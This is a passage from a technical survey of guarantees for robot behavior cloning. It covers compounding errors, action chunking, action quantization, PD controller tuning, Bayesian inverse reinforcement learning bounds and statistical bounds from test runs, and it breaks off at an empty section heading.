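Both systems settle to zero without control. Each expert stabilizes its own system and brings y to zero in a single step. If y is zero throughout the demonstrations, both experts choose u = −0.3z and v = 0, and z shrinks by the same factor of 0.6 in both systems, so no amount of such data can show which system the clone will be working in.

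Near y = 0, any smooth clone that copies this behavior acts approximately like u = k·y − 0.3z, for some number k that the demonstrations don't determine. Each step multiplies a small deviation in y by 1.2 + k in system 1 and by k − 0.95 in system 2. The deviation shrinks in system 1 only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system 2 only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, and even the best compromise, k = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step in both systems. At that rate, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1.4 after 100 steps.

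The clone does worse than a policy that does nothing. In system 1, the influence of z pulls y back toward zero without intervention. The clone has learned to cancel that influence, as the expert does, but it hasn't learned the expert's own correction of y. Doing nothing would avoid the instability, but would not imitate the expert when z is not zero.

To make sure that y gets disturbed in the first place, the full proof starts half of the runs in a separate region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the clone can learn only approximately. The resulting gap is at least a constant times

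min( 1.05^H · εₙ , 1/(M · L²) )

where εₙ is the order of error that a learner can achieve on the expert's data with n demonstrations, and L and M limit the slope and curvature of the clone. For H = 200, 1.05^H is about 17,000. The result covers every smooth clone that looks only at the current state and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise everywhere. The training method makes no difference, even if the learner knows the score function.

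This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that pouring ice is such a task, but demonstrations alone can't rule that out. A learner who knew the dynamics could consider only clones that keep the system stable. A later section describes how to verify stability for a known linear system.

If the system may be unstable on its own, the error can grow like 2^H, or about a millionfold in 20 steps, until it reaches a fixed limit. No choice of policy avoids this growth, even one with memory or randomness. The proof applies only when the state has enough dimensions, about 37 for a horizon of 50. For such tasks, a general bound that stays informative over long horizons requires either knowledge of the dynamics or a different kind of demonstration.

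### Policies that look less often

When the system is stable on its own, clones outside the smooth, single-state family can avoid the exponential growth. In a simpler problem, x⁺ is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, and the clone has no information about which. Any smooth deterministic policy magnifies deviations in one of the two cases. A policy that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x brings x to zero within two steps in both. At each step, a policy that picks one of these actions at random is equally likely to bring x to zero or triple the deviation. The average capped cost can then remain small even though a few runs deviate very far.

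Simchowitz and colleagues tested several kinds of policy on a four-dimensional version of their hard example, with 8,192 training runs and horizons of up to 32 steps. In plain behavior cloning, the error on held-out data fell during training while the deviation in rollouts rose. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by repeatedly refining random noise, did better. Action chunking, which means executing several predicted actions in a row before observing the state again, helped further and avoided the exponential growth. Yet purely random actions beat every learned policy. The experiment measured only the deviation in the unstable direction, where the system corrects itself if left alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether random actions would accomplish a task.

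Zhang and colleagues explain that chunking helps because a clone that reacts wrongly to a deviation at every step can keep making it worse. If the clone observes the state only once every 20 steps, a system with an open-loop growth factor of 0.9 shrinks a disturbance to 12% of its size before the clone reacts again. They measure trajectory error, the squared distance from the expert's states and actions, capped at 1 per step and summed over the run. With long enough chunks, this error is at most a constant times the squared action error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants.

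The theorem has two main conditions. The real system must be incrementally stable in open loop, and each chunk must consist of the actions that some stable policy would take in some simulated system, even if the simulation is inaccurate. Industrial arms often come close to meeting the first condition, because the policy sends target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm toward them. It's much harder to tell whether a trained network meets the second.

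In a simulated tool-hanging task with this kind of control, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action had much less effect, which supports the stability explanation. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that isn't open-loop stable, chunking severely hurt performance.

### Demonstrations that leave the usual path

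The two-system example depends on demonstrations in which y is always zero. If the expert's states are spread out enough, ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential growth even when the system is unstable on its own. The reason is that a smooth clone with a low average error on spread-out data must also have a low error in most of the tube around the expert's path, so the TaSIL argument applies. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is

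J(π*) − J(π) ≤ c · H · d · (C/(1 − ρ))² · (E + √η)

Here d is the number of state dimensions, E is the sum of the root-mean-square action errors over the run, and η is the probability that a state lies near the edge of the well-covered region. The constant c is at least 8 and grows with the size and curvature of the policies' outputs. The expert's loop must be incrementally stable, and both the expert and the clone must be smooth and deterministic.

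The bound depends only mildly on H, but its multiplier can still be large. For an arm with seven joint positions and seven joint velocities, a horizon of 200 and a ratio C/(1 − ρ) of 10, the multiplier exceeds 2.2 million. The bound is then vacuous unless the average action error per step is below about one two-millionth.

Few experts naturally visit a wide range of states, but an engineer can make them do so. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple method that adds random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off its usual path, and the recordings show how the expert returns. This covers the right states because a clone's action errors can only push the system in directions that the noise also pushes it, and the noise has the largest effect where the system magnifies errors most.

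The analyzed version requires half of the demonstrations to be undisturbed. In a nonlinear system, noise shifts the average path, so disturbed runs alone may never include the path the clone should follow. With the mixture, the trajectory error is at most a constant times H/σ² times the squared action error on the mixed data, where σ is the noise level. More noise therefore improves the bound, up to a limit set by the smoothness of the expert and the system.

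In HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger, although it collects all its data before anyone runs the clone. Recording the intended actions was essential, because training on the noisy ones ruined the clone. On a real robot arm, random disturbances may be unacceptable during delicate work, such as carrying a full cup of ice across a table.

### Adding local feedback

Human experts pose a further problem because their behavior may not come from any stable policy. When a person varies the side on which to pass an obstacle, two nearby starts can lead to very different paths. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, therefore drop the assumption that the expert is stable and build stability into what the clone learns. For every recorded state x̄ and action ū, an algorithm computes a matrix K and forms the local controller

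u = ū + K · (x − x̄)

This controller gives exactly the expert's action at the recorded state, and at nearby states it steers back toward the recorded path. The clone learns to predict short sequences of such controllers instead of raw actions.

Computing K normally requires a model of the dynamics that is accurate over single steps, such as a simulator, but it does not require long-range planning. The theory requires smooth dynamics and does not settle how to handle contact between objects, which excludes much of what the ice-pouring arm does with the cup.

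Under these conditions, errors compound at most linearly in the number of chunks. For a tolerance ε, the theorem limits the probability that the clone's state or action at any given step differs from the expert's by more than ε, with the two sets of runs paired as favorably as possible. The method adds random noise to the clone's observations both in training and in deployment, which prevents tiny changes in observation from abruptly changing the clone's choice of path. If each observation contains a single state, one term of the bound is proportional to

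ε · H · (√d + log(1/ε))

where H counts chunks. With 20 chunks, 14 state dimensions and ε = 0.01, this term is already 1.7 before any constants, which is vacuous for a probability. With ε = 0.001 it falls to 0.2, but another term then multiplies the learning error by a million.

The guarantee also applies to each step separately. That is enough to bound a score that adds up smoothly over the steps, but not a success criterion that depends on the whole run unless the expert's behavior depends only on the recent past.

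Block and colleagues trained clones to fly a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor. A clone trained on one demonstration with local controllers and strong observation noise outperformed one trained on ten demonstrations without either, though its results varied widely between training runs. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the matrices K contain information about the dynamics that the ten plain demonstrations don't.

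### Rounding actions to a grid

Many recent robot policies use the same kind of network as language models, one that predicts an item from a finite list. To use these networks on robots, engineers round each command to one of a fixed set of values. The log-loss guarantees for discrete actions then seem to apply, because the policy can again match the expert exactly, but the robot executes the rounded commands, and the rounding errors propagate through the dynamics like any other errors.

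Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the two sources of error together. Suppose the system is incrementally stable, the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state, and the policies that training can choose from include the rounded version of the expert's. For a stochastic expert and up to one point per step, the gap is then at most of order

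H · √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + H² · ε_q

where ε_q is the rounding error. Only the first term shrinks with more demonstrations. If commands range from −1 to 1 and the grid divides this range into 256 equal bins, ε_q is at most 0.0039. With a horizon of 200, the second term is about 156 points out of 200, before any constants. Reducing it to 10 points would take 4,000 bins.

With equal bins, the H² term can disappear for a deterministic expert only if the expert's action changes little with the state. For example, if the system magnifies lasting errors up to tenfold, the action must change by less than a tenth as much as the state.

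The choice of grid also matters. Some systems learn their representative actions from data, which can make the average rounding error on the demonstrations very small. Cao and Xie construct a stable task with a smooth expert where a policy using such a grid loses a fixed share of the score, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Equal bins limit the rounding error in every state, but a learned grid with a low average error on the expert's states can still have large errors in nearby states.

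A proposed remedy reduces the rounding term to H · ε_q, or about 0.8 points in the same example. The learner also fits a model of the dynamics, uses it to simulate a whole run from the starting state, and sends the simulated actions to the robot without looking at the real state again. This requires the learned model to be accurate over the full horizon. No method that trains on rounded data can do better than order H · ε_q in the worst case.

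### Stiffness and damping

For robot arms that follow target positions, the low-level controller determines how strongly action errors affect the motion. A common type, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, pushes each joint toward its target with a force equal to the remaining distance times the stiffness (Kp), and resists motion with a force equal to the speed times the damping (Kd). *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) found that behavior cloning works best with low stiffness and high damping.

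Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives a failure bound that helps explain this. A run fails if the joints ever stray more than a distance r from the expert's positions. For n joints and T steps,

P(failure) ≤ 2n(T + 1) · exp( −r² / (2n · Γ · (V + s)) )

V is the squared action error on held-back demonstrations, s is a margin for how much larger the error may be in the clone's own rollouts, and Γ measures how strongly the controller passes action errors on to joint positions. The stability check depends on the product of Γ and the error. For a single joint with random action errors of variance σ² per unit of time, the variance of the position settles at σ² · Kp/(2Kd), so halving the stiffness Kp or doubling the damping Kd halves it.

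Stiff controllers can lower the validation loss by making the expert's commands easier to predict, but also make each remaining error more harmful. Seo trained separate clones for four controller settings on a simulated task of moving a can. The last column gives the clone's action error near its own rollouts times the square of its response to a small test pulse.

| Stiffness | Damping | Validation loss | Runs that strayed too far | Error × squared response |
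|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0.679 | 0% | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| High | High | 0.382 | 1.3% | 1.7 × 10⁶ |
| Low | Low | 0.714 | 21.3% | 2.4 × 10⁶ |
| High | Low | 0.270 | 89.3% | 1.4 × 10⁸ |

The setting with the lowest validation loss was by far the worst, while ranking by the product put all four settings in the correct order. The test was small, with three trained clones per setting, and "strayed too far" refers to the joints, not to whether the arm placed the can.

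The bound is much too loose to use as a probability. In a simulation of a single joint over 50 steps, the best setting failed in 1% of runs, but the formula gives a value above 1.

The derivation also assumes that the clone's errors are independent from step to step. In the scalar example with a growth factor of 0.9, independent errors of typical size e produce a typical deviation of 2.3e, compared with 10e for a constant error. A clone that consistently reaches too far to the left is closer to the constant-error case. More seriously, the margin s has to cover the difference between the expert's states and the clone's. Seo takes s from a standard generalization argument, but such arguments apply to new data from the same distribution. The two-system example shows how badly a clone can do on states the demonstrations never reach.

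### What a practitioner can check

An engineer can test open-loop stability by replaying the same recorded commands from several slightly different starting positions and measuring whether the paths converge. The measurement should include the objects as well as the arm. Under position control, the gripper will probably return to the same path, but if it starts 5 millimeters off and knocks the cup over, the rest of the replay won't set the cup upright. The test can reveal instability but can't prove stability, because the definition covers every pair of starting states and every sequence of actions.

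The clone's own loop needs a separate test. The engineer can use Seo's pulses, disturbing a single action while the clone is running and measuring how far the arm strays from an undisturbed run. This is best done first in simulation and repeated for different gains and chunk lengths. Without running the clone, the engineer can hold out some noise-disturbed demonstrations from training and measure the clone's error on them, which checks its behavior both on and near the usual path.

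Turning these measurements into a certificate would require values for C, ρ and the smoothness of the expert, and nobody can measure these directly for a human demonstrator or a cup of loose ice. The clone's smoothness is also hard to estimate, since limits calculated from a network's weights can grow exponentially with its depth, as Block and colleagues point out. Small errors can have large effects. If an engineer estimates ρ as 0.9 and the true value is 0.99, C/(1 − ρ) is ten times larger than estimated, and the bound for spread-out demonstrations is a hundred times larger. The results are therefore more useful for choosing gains, chunk lengths and demonstrations than for calculating how often the arm will succeed.

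## Bounding performance when the score must be inferred from demonstrations

A tester can know exactly how the ice-pouring clone behaves and still not know how well it performs. Suppose it gets 90% of the ice into the sink and drops 10% on the table. If the score is the share that lands in the sink minus k times the share spilled, the clone scores 0.9 − 0.1k, which is 0.8 for k = 1 and 0 for k = 9. If k were known, test runs would be enough, as the next section explains. But sometimes nobody can specify k, and the only evidence of its value is how carefully the expert avoided spilling.

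Bounds on the imitation gap avoid this problem by comparing the clone with the expert under whatever score applies. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the score from the expert's behavior. It looks for a reward function r, which assigns to each state the part of the score earned there. This lets a clone get credit for pouring better than a clumsy expert. But many reward functions fit the same behavior. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different reward functions can share an optimal policy, so we can't tell them apart by watching that policy.

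### Stating the problem

Brown and colleagues call the task high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. The tester has a set of demonstrations D, a policy π to evaluate, a permitted error probability δ, and a statistic g(π, r), such as the expected score of π under r. The tester doesn't know the demonstrator's true reward function r*. The goal is to compute a lower limit ĝ from π and D such that

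Pr( g(π, r*) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Their solution is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what the tester believes before seeing any demonstrations. A likelihood then gives the probability of the demonstrations under each reward function, and multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the updated distribution. The usual likelihood assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses action a in state x with probability

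P(a | x, r) = exp( β · Qᵣ(x, a) ) / Σ_b exp( β · Qᵣ(x, b) )

Here Qᵣ(x, a) is the expected score from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how rational the expert is. If one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other, the expert picks it 52% of the time with β = 1, 73% with β = 10, and 99% with β = 50.

A computer then samples reward functions from the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. It calculates the clone's score under each one and takes a low quantile of those scores. This takes little computation if every reward function is a weighted sum of the same features, such as ice poured and ice spilled. The expected score is then w · Φ(π), where w is the vector of weights and Φ(π) is the vector of average feature totals in the clone's runs. The tester measures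 Φ(π) once, from test runs or simulation, and reuses it for every sampled w.

The probability in this bound is a posterior probability, unlike the confidence level defined earlier, which held for any true success rate. A Bayesian 95% matches the long-run share of correct bounds only if the true reward functions across tasks follow the prior and experts choose actions according to the likelihood model.

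### Two separate probabilities

Suppose the computer samples 100 values of k for the ice-pouring clone, and the five largest are 9, 8, 7, 6.5 and 6. The clone's five lowest scores are then 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. The fifth-worst score, 0.3, is an estimate of the posterior's 5% quantile. If the estimate is right, the clone has a 95% posterior probability of scoring at least 0.3 under the expert's true k.

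But 100 samples give only a rough estimate of the quantile. The number of samples at or below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a probability of 5%. The chance that this number is five or more is only 56%, so the fifth-worst score overstates the quantile almost half the time. The chance that it is two or more is 96%, so a tester who wants to be 95% confident of not overstating the quantile must report the second-worst score, 0.1.

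With 10,000 independent samples, the tester could report the 464th-worst score, which will usually be very close to the 500th. Drawing more samples therefore removes nearly all of the uncertainty about where the quantile lies, but it doesn't change the 5% posterior probability that the clone scores lower under the expert's true k. Only more evidence about what the expert wants can narrow the posterior. If Φ(π) is estimated from a few test runs, the tester also has to allow for the error in that estimate.

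### Early results on grids and a simulated road

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to bound a policy's loss, defined as how far it falls short of the best possible policy under the expert's reward function. Because high losses are the bad outcomes, they bounded a high quantile of the loss, its value-at-risk, taken over reward functions instead of rollouts. Their baseline was a worst-case bound. If the expert is optimal, the loss is w · (Φ(π*) − Φ(π)), which can't exceed the largest difference in any single feature when the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. The baseline therefore allows for every such weighting, however poorly it explains the expert's actions.

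They tested both bounds in 200 random grid worlds of 9 × 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types with unknown rewards, and 30% of moves went sideways. The value-at-risk bounds were much tighter than the feature-count baseline and rarely fell below the true loss. On the same grids, they also compared their method with an older theoretical bound that depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their content:

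| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, 95% level | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Value-at-risk, 99% level | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Older theoretical bound | 143 | 64 | 48 | 100% |

Rewards in these worlds differ by at most 1 per step and the effective horizon is 10 steps, so no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound is therefore vacuous in all three columns. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring it down to 0.94.

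In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies using a single collision-free demonstration of 100 steps. One policy kept to the right and avoided other cars, one ignored traffic, and one tried to hit other cars. The value-at-risk bounds for these policies were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, respectively, which is the correct order. The feature-count baseline gave 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11, ranking the safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so keeping right produced a large difference in the lane features, while collisions were too rare to produce a large difference.

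These conditions favored the method. Programs generated all the demonstrations, and in the grid worlds the true reward was a weighted sum of the known features, with weights drawn from the same prior that the method assumed.

### Learning from rankings

Computing Qᵣ requires solving the whole task again for every candidate reward function. For an Atari video game, Brown and colleagues estimated that a single sample would take more than ten hours of training. Their alternative, Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation), learns from rankings of demonstrations. If demonstrations i and j have total rewards rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability of ranking j above i is

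exp(β · rⱼ) / ( exp(β · rᵢ) + exp(β · rⱼ) )

This formula can be computed without solving the task. A neural network first learns 64 features from the demonstrations, and the sampling then varies only the weights on those features. With these changes, a laptop could draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

The researchers gave the method 12 mediocre demonstrations per game, ranked by their true scores. They then evaluated partly trained policies, labelled A (worst) to D (best), and a policy that does nothing. For Breakout they added a policy trained on the most probable reward function.

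| Game | Policy | Mean over sampled rewards | 5% quantile | True game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

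In Beam Rider, the idle policy had the highest mean, probably because many sampled reward functions gave a small reward for every step and an idle game lasts almost 100,000 steps. The 5% quantile revealed the risk. In Breakout, the quantile was less useful because it ranked the idle policy above A and the best policy last. The best policy ranked last because it hit layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached. Ranking one run from the idle policy and one from the best policy, then repeating the inference, corrected both errors. The new quantiles were −13.5 for the idle policy and 289 for the best one.

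The quantiles are in units of the learned reward, not game points. The experiment can therefore test whether they rank policies correctly, but not whether a 95% bound holds 95% of the time.

### Later tests and extensions

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) divides the loss by the difference in performance between the best policy and a random one, which makes the loss easier to interpret. A robot can then keep asking for demonstrations until, for example, the bound on its loss is below 5% of that difference. On 5 × 5 grids, the bounds were almost always correct and came close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

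Any such bound depends on how accurately the algorithm samples the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 random 8 × 8 grids by counting how often a state's true reward fell inside its 90% interval. It did so 89% of the time with a slow reference sampler, 90% with the paper's faster approximation, and only 52% with an earlier fast approximation. A bound based on the earlier approximation could be badly overconfident even if every assumption about the expert were true. Because the simulated experts followed the assumed model, the test supports the calculations but not the model. The new method also works from raw pixels in two Atari games, but the researchers checked the intervals only on grids.

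The same experiment shows how pessimistic an accurate posterior can be. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, the best policy averaged −4 over the worst 10% of sampled reward functions. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the best policy did not avoid the others, whose rewards might have been very low.

A tester can reduce this uncertainty by choosing where the expert should demonstrate next. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the value-at-risk bound to make the choice. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proved the first guarantee on how many requests a learner needs when the expert makes mistakes. The guarantee assumes the learner knows β and the dynamics. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, β = 4 and γ = 0.9, the formula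 gives about 1.5 trillion requests to find a policy that, with 90% posterior probability, loses less than 0.1. In simulations on grids of that size with two starting cells, a variant of the method needed about 50 requests.

A prior isn't always necessary. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove that the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities can stand in for the unknown reward. It gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, though not the value of either one. Suppose the expert in a one-step task grips the cup carefully 90% of the time and hastily 10%. The careful grip is then worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more than the hasty one. A clone that grips hastily 20% of the time loses an average of 0.22 units relative to the expert. The resulting confidence intervals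 become accurate as the number of demonstrations grows, but they require an expert who chooses by a Boltzmann-type rule and takes each available action at least some of the time. The units depend on how random the expert is, so a loss of 0.22 doesn't translate into a success rate.

### How a wrong model of the expert gives a confident wrong bound

Suppose there are only two candidate scores for ice pouring, and the prior gives them equal probability. The first penalizes spills, so carrying the cup slowly scores 0.1 more than carrying it quickly. Under the second, carrying it slowly scores 0.1 less. The clone carries the cup quickly and scores 0.4 under the first and 0.9 under the second. The first is the true score, but the expert carried the cup quickly in all ten demonstrations because the joystick made slow movements impossible.

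Each hurried demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the second score by e^(0.1β). With β = 1, ten demonstrations raise the odds to 2.7 to 1. The true score still has a probability of 27%, so the bound, which is the 5% quantile, is 0.4, and this is correct. With β = 10, the odds rise to 22,000 to 1 and the bound is 0.9, which is false. With β = 1, 100 hurried demonstrations would produce the same odds, so the lower β only delays the error. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such mistakes about what the expert could have done, and finds that in the most extreme case they push the inference strongly toward the opposite of the true reward.

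When Brown and Niekum's simulated expert acted at random 20% of the time, the bounds were highly accurate with β between 1 and 10 but often fell below the true loss with β = 50. Earlier studies had used values from 25 to 500. With unlimited data, the inferred ranking of policies stays correct even if β is wrong, because multiplying all rewards by a constant can compensate for the error. But a bound also depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much weight each demonstration carries.

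Systematic biases are harder to handle than random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational expert harmed inference far more than the irrational behavior did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away. The Boltzmann model can explain this only if the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

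Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the expert can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof changes the expert's behavior at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the model error. They warn that someone who relies on this bound when the condition doesn't hold could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, and the inferred reward improved as the assumed model approached that policy. This is encouraging for reward inference, but it doesn't bound performance, because in some environments a small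 error in the reward can have a large effect on it.

Missing features can cause similar errors. If the features include the ice in the sink but not the ice on the table, no sampled reward function can penalize spills directly, and the posterior can be narrow but wrong. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work. The prior matters most when there are few demonstrations, and Brown and Niekum tested only a uniform prior.

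### What a tester can check

A tester can simulate experts with known reward functions and count how often the bound holds, which checks the sampling but not the model of the human expert. Held-out demonstrations provide some evidence about that model. If the model assigns 99% probability to actions that the expert takes only 80% of the time, β is probably too high. But the tester can't use demonstrations to distinguish an expert who prefers speed from one whose joystick prevents slow movements, because both produce the same demonstrations.

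Separating those explanations requires another kind of evidence, such as the expert's ranking of some of the clone's runs against slower, more careful ones and a run in which the arm does nothing. The tester can also repeat the calculation with several plausible values of β, priors and sets of features, and report the lowest bound. In the joystick example, including β = 1 would have lowered the bound from 0.9 to the correct 0.4 after ten demonstrations, but not after 100.

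## Bounding the success rate from test runs

The methods described so far infer the clone's performance from what the expert did. If testers can safely run the clone, it is simpler to count its successes and calculate how low its true success rate could plausibly be. This requires only a score for each rollout and i.i.d. results, with no assumptions about the demonstrations, the network or the dynamics.

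### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a choice made after seeing results can invalidate the bound.

1. Define the population of conditions, such as the cups, their positions on the counter and the lighting, and how often each occurs.
2. Define the score, including the time limit and how to count a run that a person has to stop.
3. Choose the confidence level and the number of runs.
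4. Freeze the clone, and let a random number generator draw the conditions for each run.
5. Carry out all the planned runs, record every result and compute the bound.

The time limit in step 2 is easy to overlook. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute found that its policies turned a mug upright more often on a real arm than in simulation. The simulator ended every run at a fixed time, while the operators of the real arm decided when to stop. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, the real success rate was about as low as the simulated one.

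The random draw in step 4 allows the test results to be applied to deployment. If a tester instead picks twenty cup positions that look representative, the result applies only to those twenty positions, not the whole counter. Even with random draws, the bound covers only the population from step 1. A later section discusses conditions outside that population.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose the clone succeeds in k of n runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of k or more successes is

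P(X ≥ k) = Σᵢ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs succeed. This chance rises with p. The Clopper–Pearson bound B is the value of p at which it equals α. With α = 0.05, B can lie above the true success rate only if the clone had a lucky series with a probability of less than 5%, so the bound is valid at the 95% level.

If every run succeeds, the sum has only one term, pⁿ, and the bound is

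B = α^(1/n)

Ten successes in ten runs therefore certify a success rate of only 74%, because a clone that succeeds 74% of the time has a 5% chance of doing equally well. Solving for n gives the number of failure-free runs needed to certify a given rate, n ≥ ln α / ln p. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Success rate to certify | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure | 99% confidence, no failures |
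|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 runs | 22 runs | 21 runs |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |

As a rule of thumb, if a policy completes n test runs without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more runs, but each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many.

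A tester should plan for more than the minimum of 59 runs. A clone with a true success rate of 97% has only a 17% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, so a tester who budgets exactly 59 will usually fail to certify that the clone succeeds at least 95% of the time. Even with a true success rate of 99%, the chance is only 55%.

### Rare and severe failures

Suppose a robot scalds someone once in 10,000 runs. A test of 299 runs has a 97% chance of including no such accident, in which case it would certify a success rate of at least 99%. That would be correct, but a 99% success rate could still mean 100 accidents in 10,000 runs. Ruling out an accident rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an accident.

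Driving is an extreme case because road crashes in the United States kill only about one person per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a run, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimates that this would take more than 12 years with 100 cars driving day and night, or about six weeks with 10,000 cars. But putting 10,000 unproven cars on public roads exposes people to the risk that the test is supposed to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

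Test runs are therefore good for finding out whether a robot arm usually works, but not for showing that it almost never does something terrible. Simulation can supply many more runs, but it has its own complications.

### A tighter bound that uses a random number

The Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary because the number of successes is always a whole number. After ten runs, the bound is 61% for nine successes and 74% for ten. If the true success rate is 70%, the bound is wrong only when all ten runs succeed, which happens 2.8% of the time. The actual confidence at that success rate is therefore 97.2%, higher than the 95% the tester asked for.

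Vincent and colleagues use a less common bound that removes this slack. The tester draws a random number U between 0 and 1, adds it to the number of successes, and computes a bound that increases smoothly with the total. For n successes in n runs, the bound is

B = (α / (1 − U))^(1/n)

or 100% if U is above 1 − α. With U = 0, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For ten successes in ten runs, U = 0.5 raises the bound from 74% to 79%. The probability that the bound is correct is exactly 95%, whatever the clone's true success rate. Statisticians call the bound uniformly most accurate, which means that no other bound with the same confidence is less likely to fall below any given value under the true rate. It therefore also has the smallest possible expected shortage at every true rate.

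For a true rate p, the expected shortage is the area under the curve of P(B ≤ p₀) from p₀ = 0 to p₀ = p. This area can have several peaks as p varies, so an ordinary search for its largest value, the maximum expected shortage, might stop at the wrong peak. Vincent and colleagues published the first practical method guaranteed to find the highest peak, along with software that computes it. For 50 runs at 95% confidence, the maximum expected shortage is 11.8 percentage points.

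However, because this bound depends on a random number, two testers with identical results can report different bounds. After ten successes in ten runs, one tester in twenty will report a success rate of "at least 100%". A tester who redraws U until the bound looks good also loses the guarantee. Randomizing helps most with small samples, so for a few hundred runs it is reasonable to use Clopper–Pearson and avoid explaining the random draw.

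### Bounding the whole distribution of scores

When the score is a quantity, such as the share of the ice that lands in the sink, the tester can bound its entire distribution. Let F(x) be the long-run share of rollouts that score x or less, and Fₙ(x) the corresponding share among the n test runs. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality implies that, with confidence 1 − α,

F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ) for every x at once.

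At 95% confidence, the offset is 0.173 for 50 runs and 0.387 for ten. Vincent and colleagues use an exact version that is always tighter, with offsets of 0.170 for 50 runs and 0.369 for ten.

Suppose that in 5 of 50 pours, at most 80% of the ice reached the sink. With 95% confidence, no more than 27% of all pours will be this bad. Because the bound holds for every threshold, the tester can choose 80% after looking at the data. If the tester had chosen it in advance, they could have counted pours above 80% as successes and used the Clopper–Pearson calculation, which limits bad pours to 20%.

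This flexibility requires many more runs when the worst outcomes matter most. The bound on F(x) is 0.17 even below the lowest test score, so 50 runs can't limit how badly the worst 17% of rollouts go. This method requires nearly 600 runs to give a useful bound on the value-at-risk at the 95% level. By contrast, 59 runs that all stay within a spill limit chosen in advance are enough to show that at least 95% of rollouts will do so.

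### Testing the bounds on changed scenes

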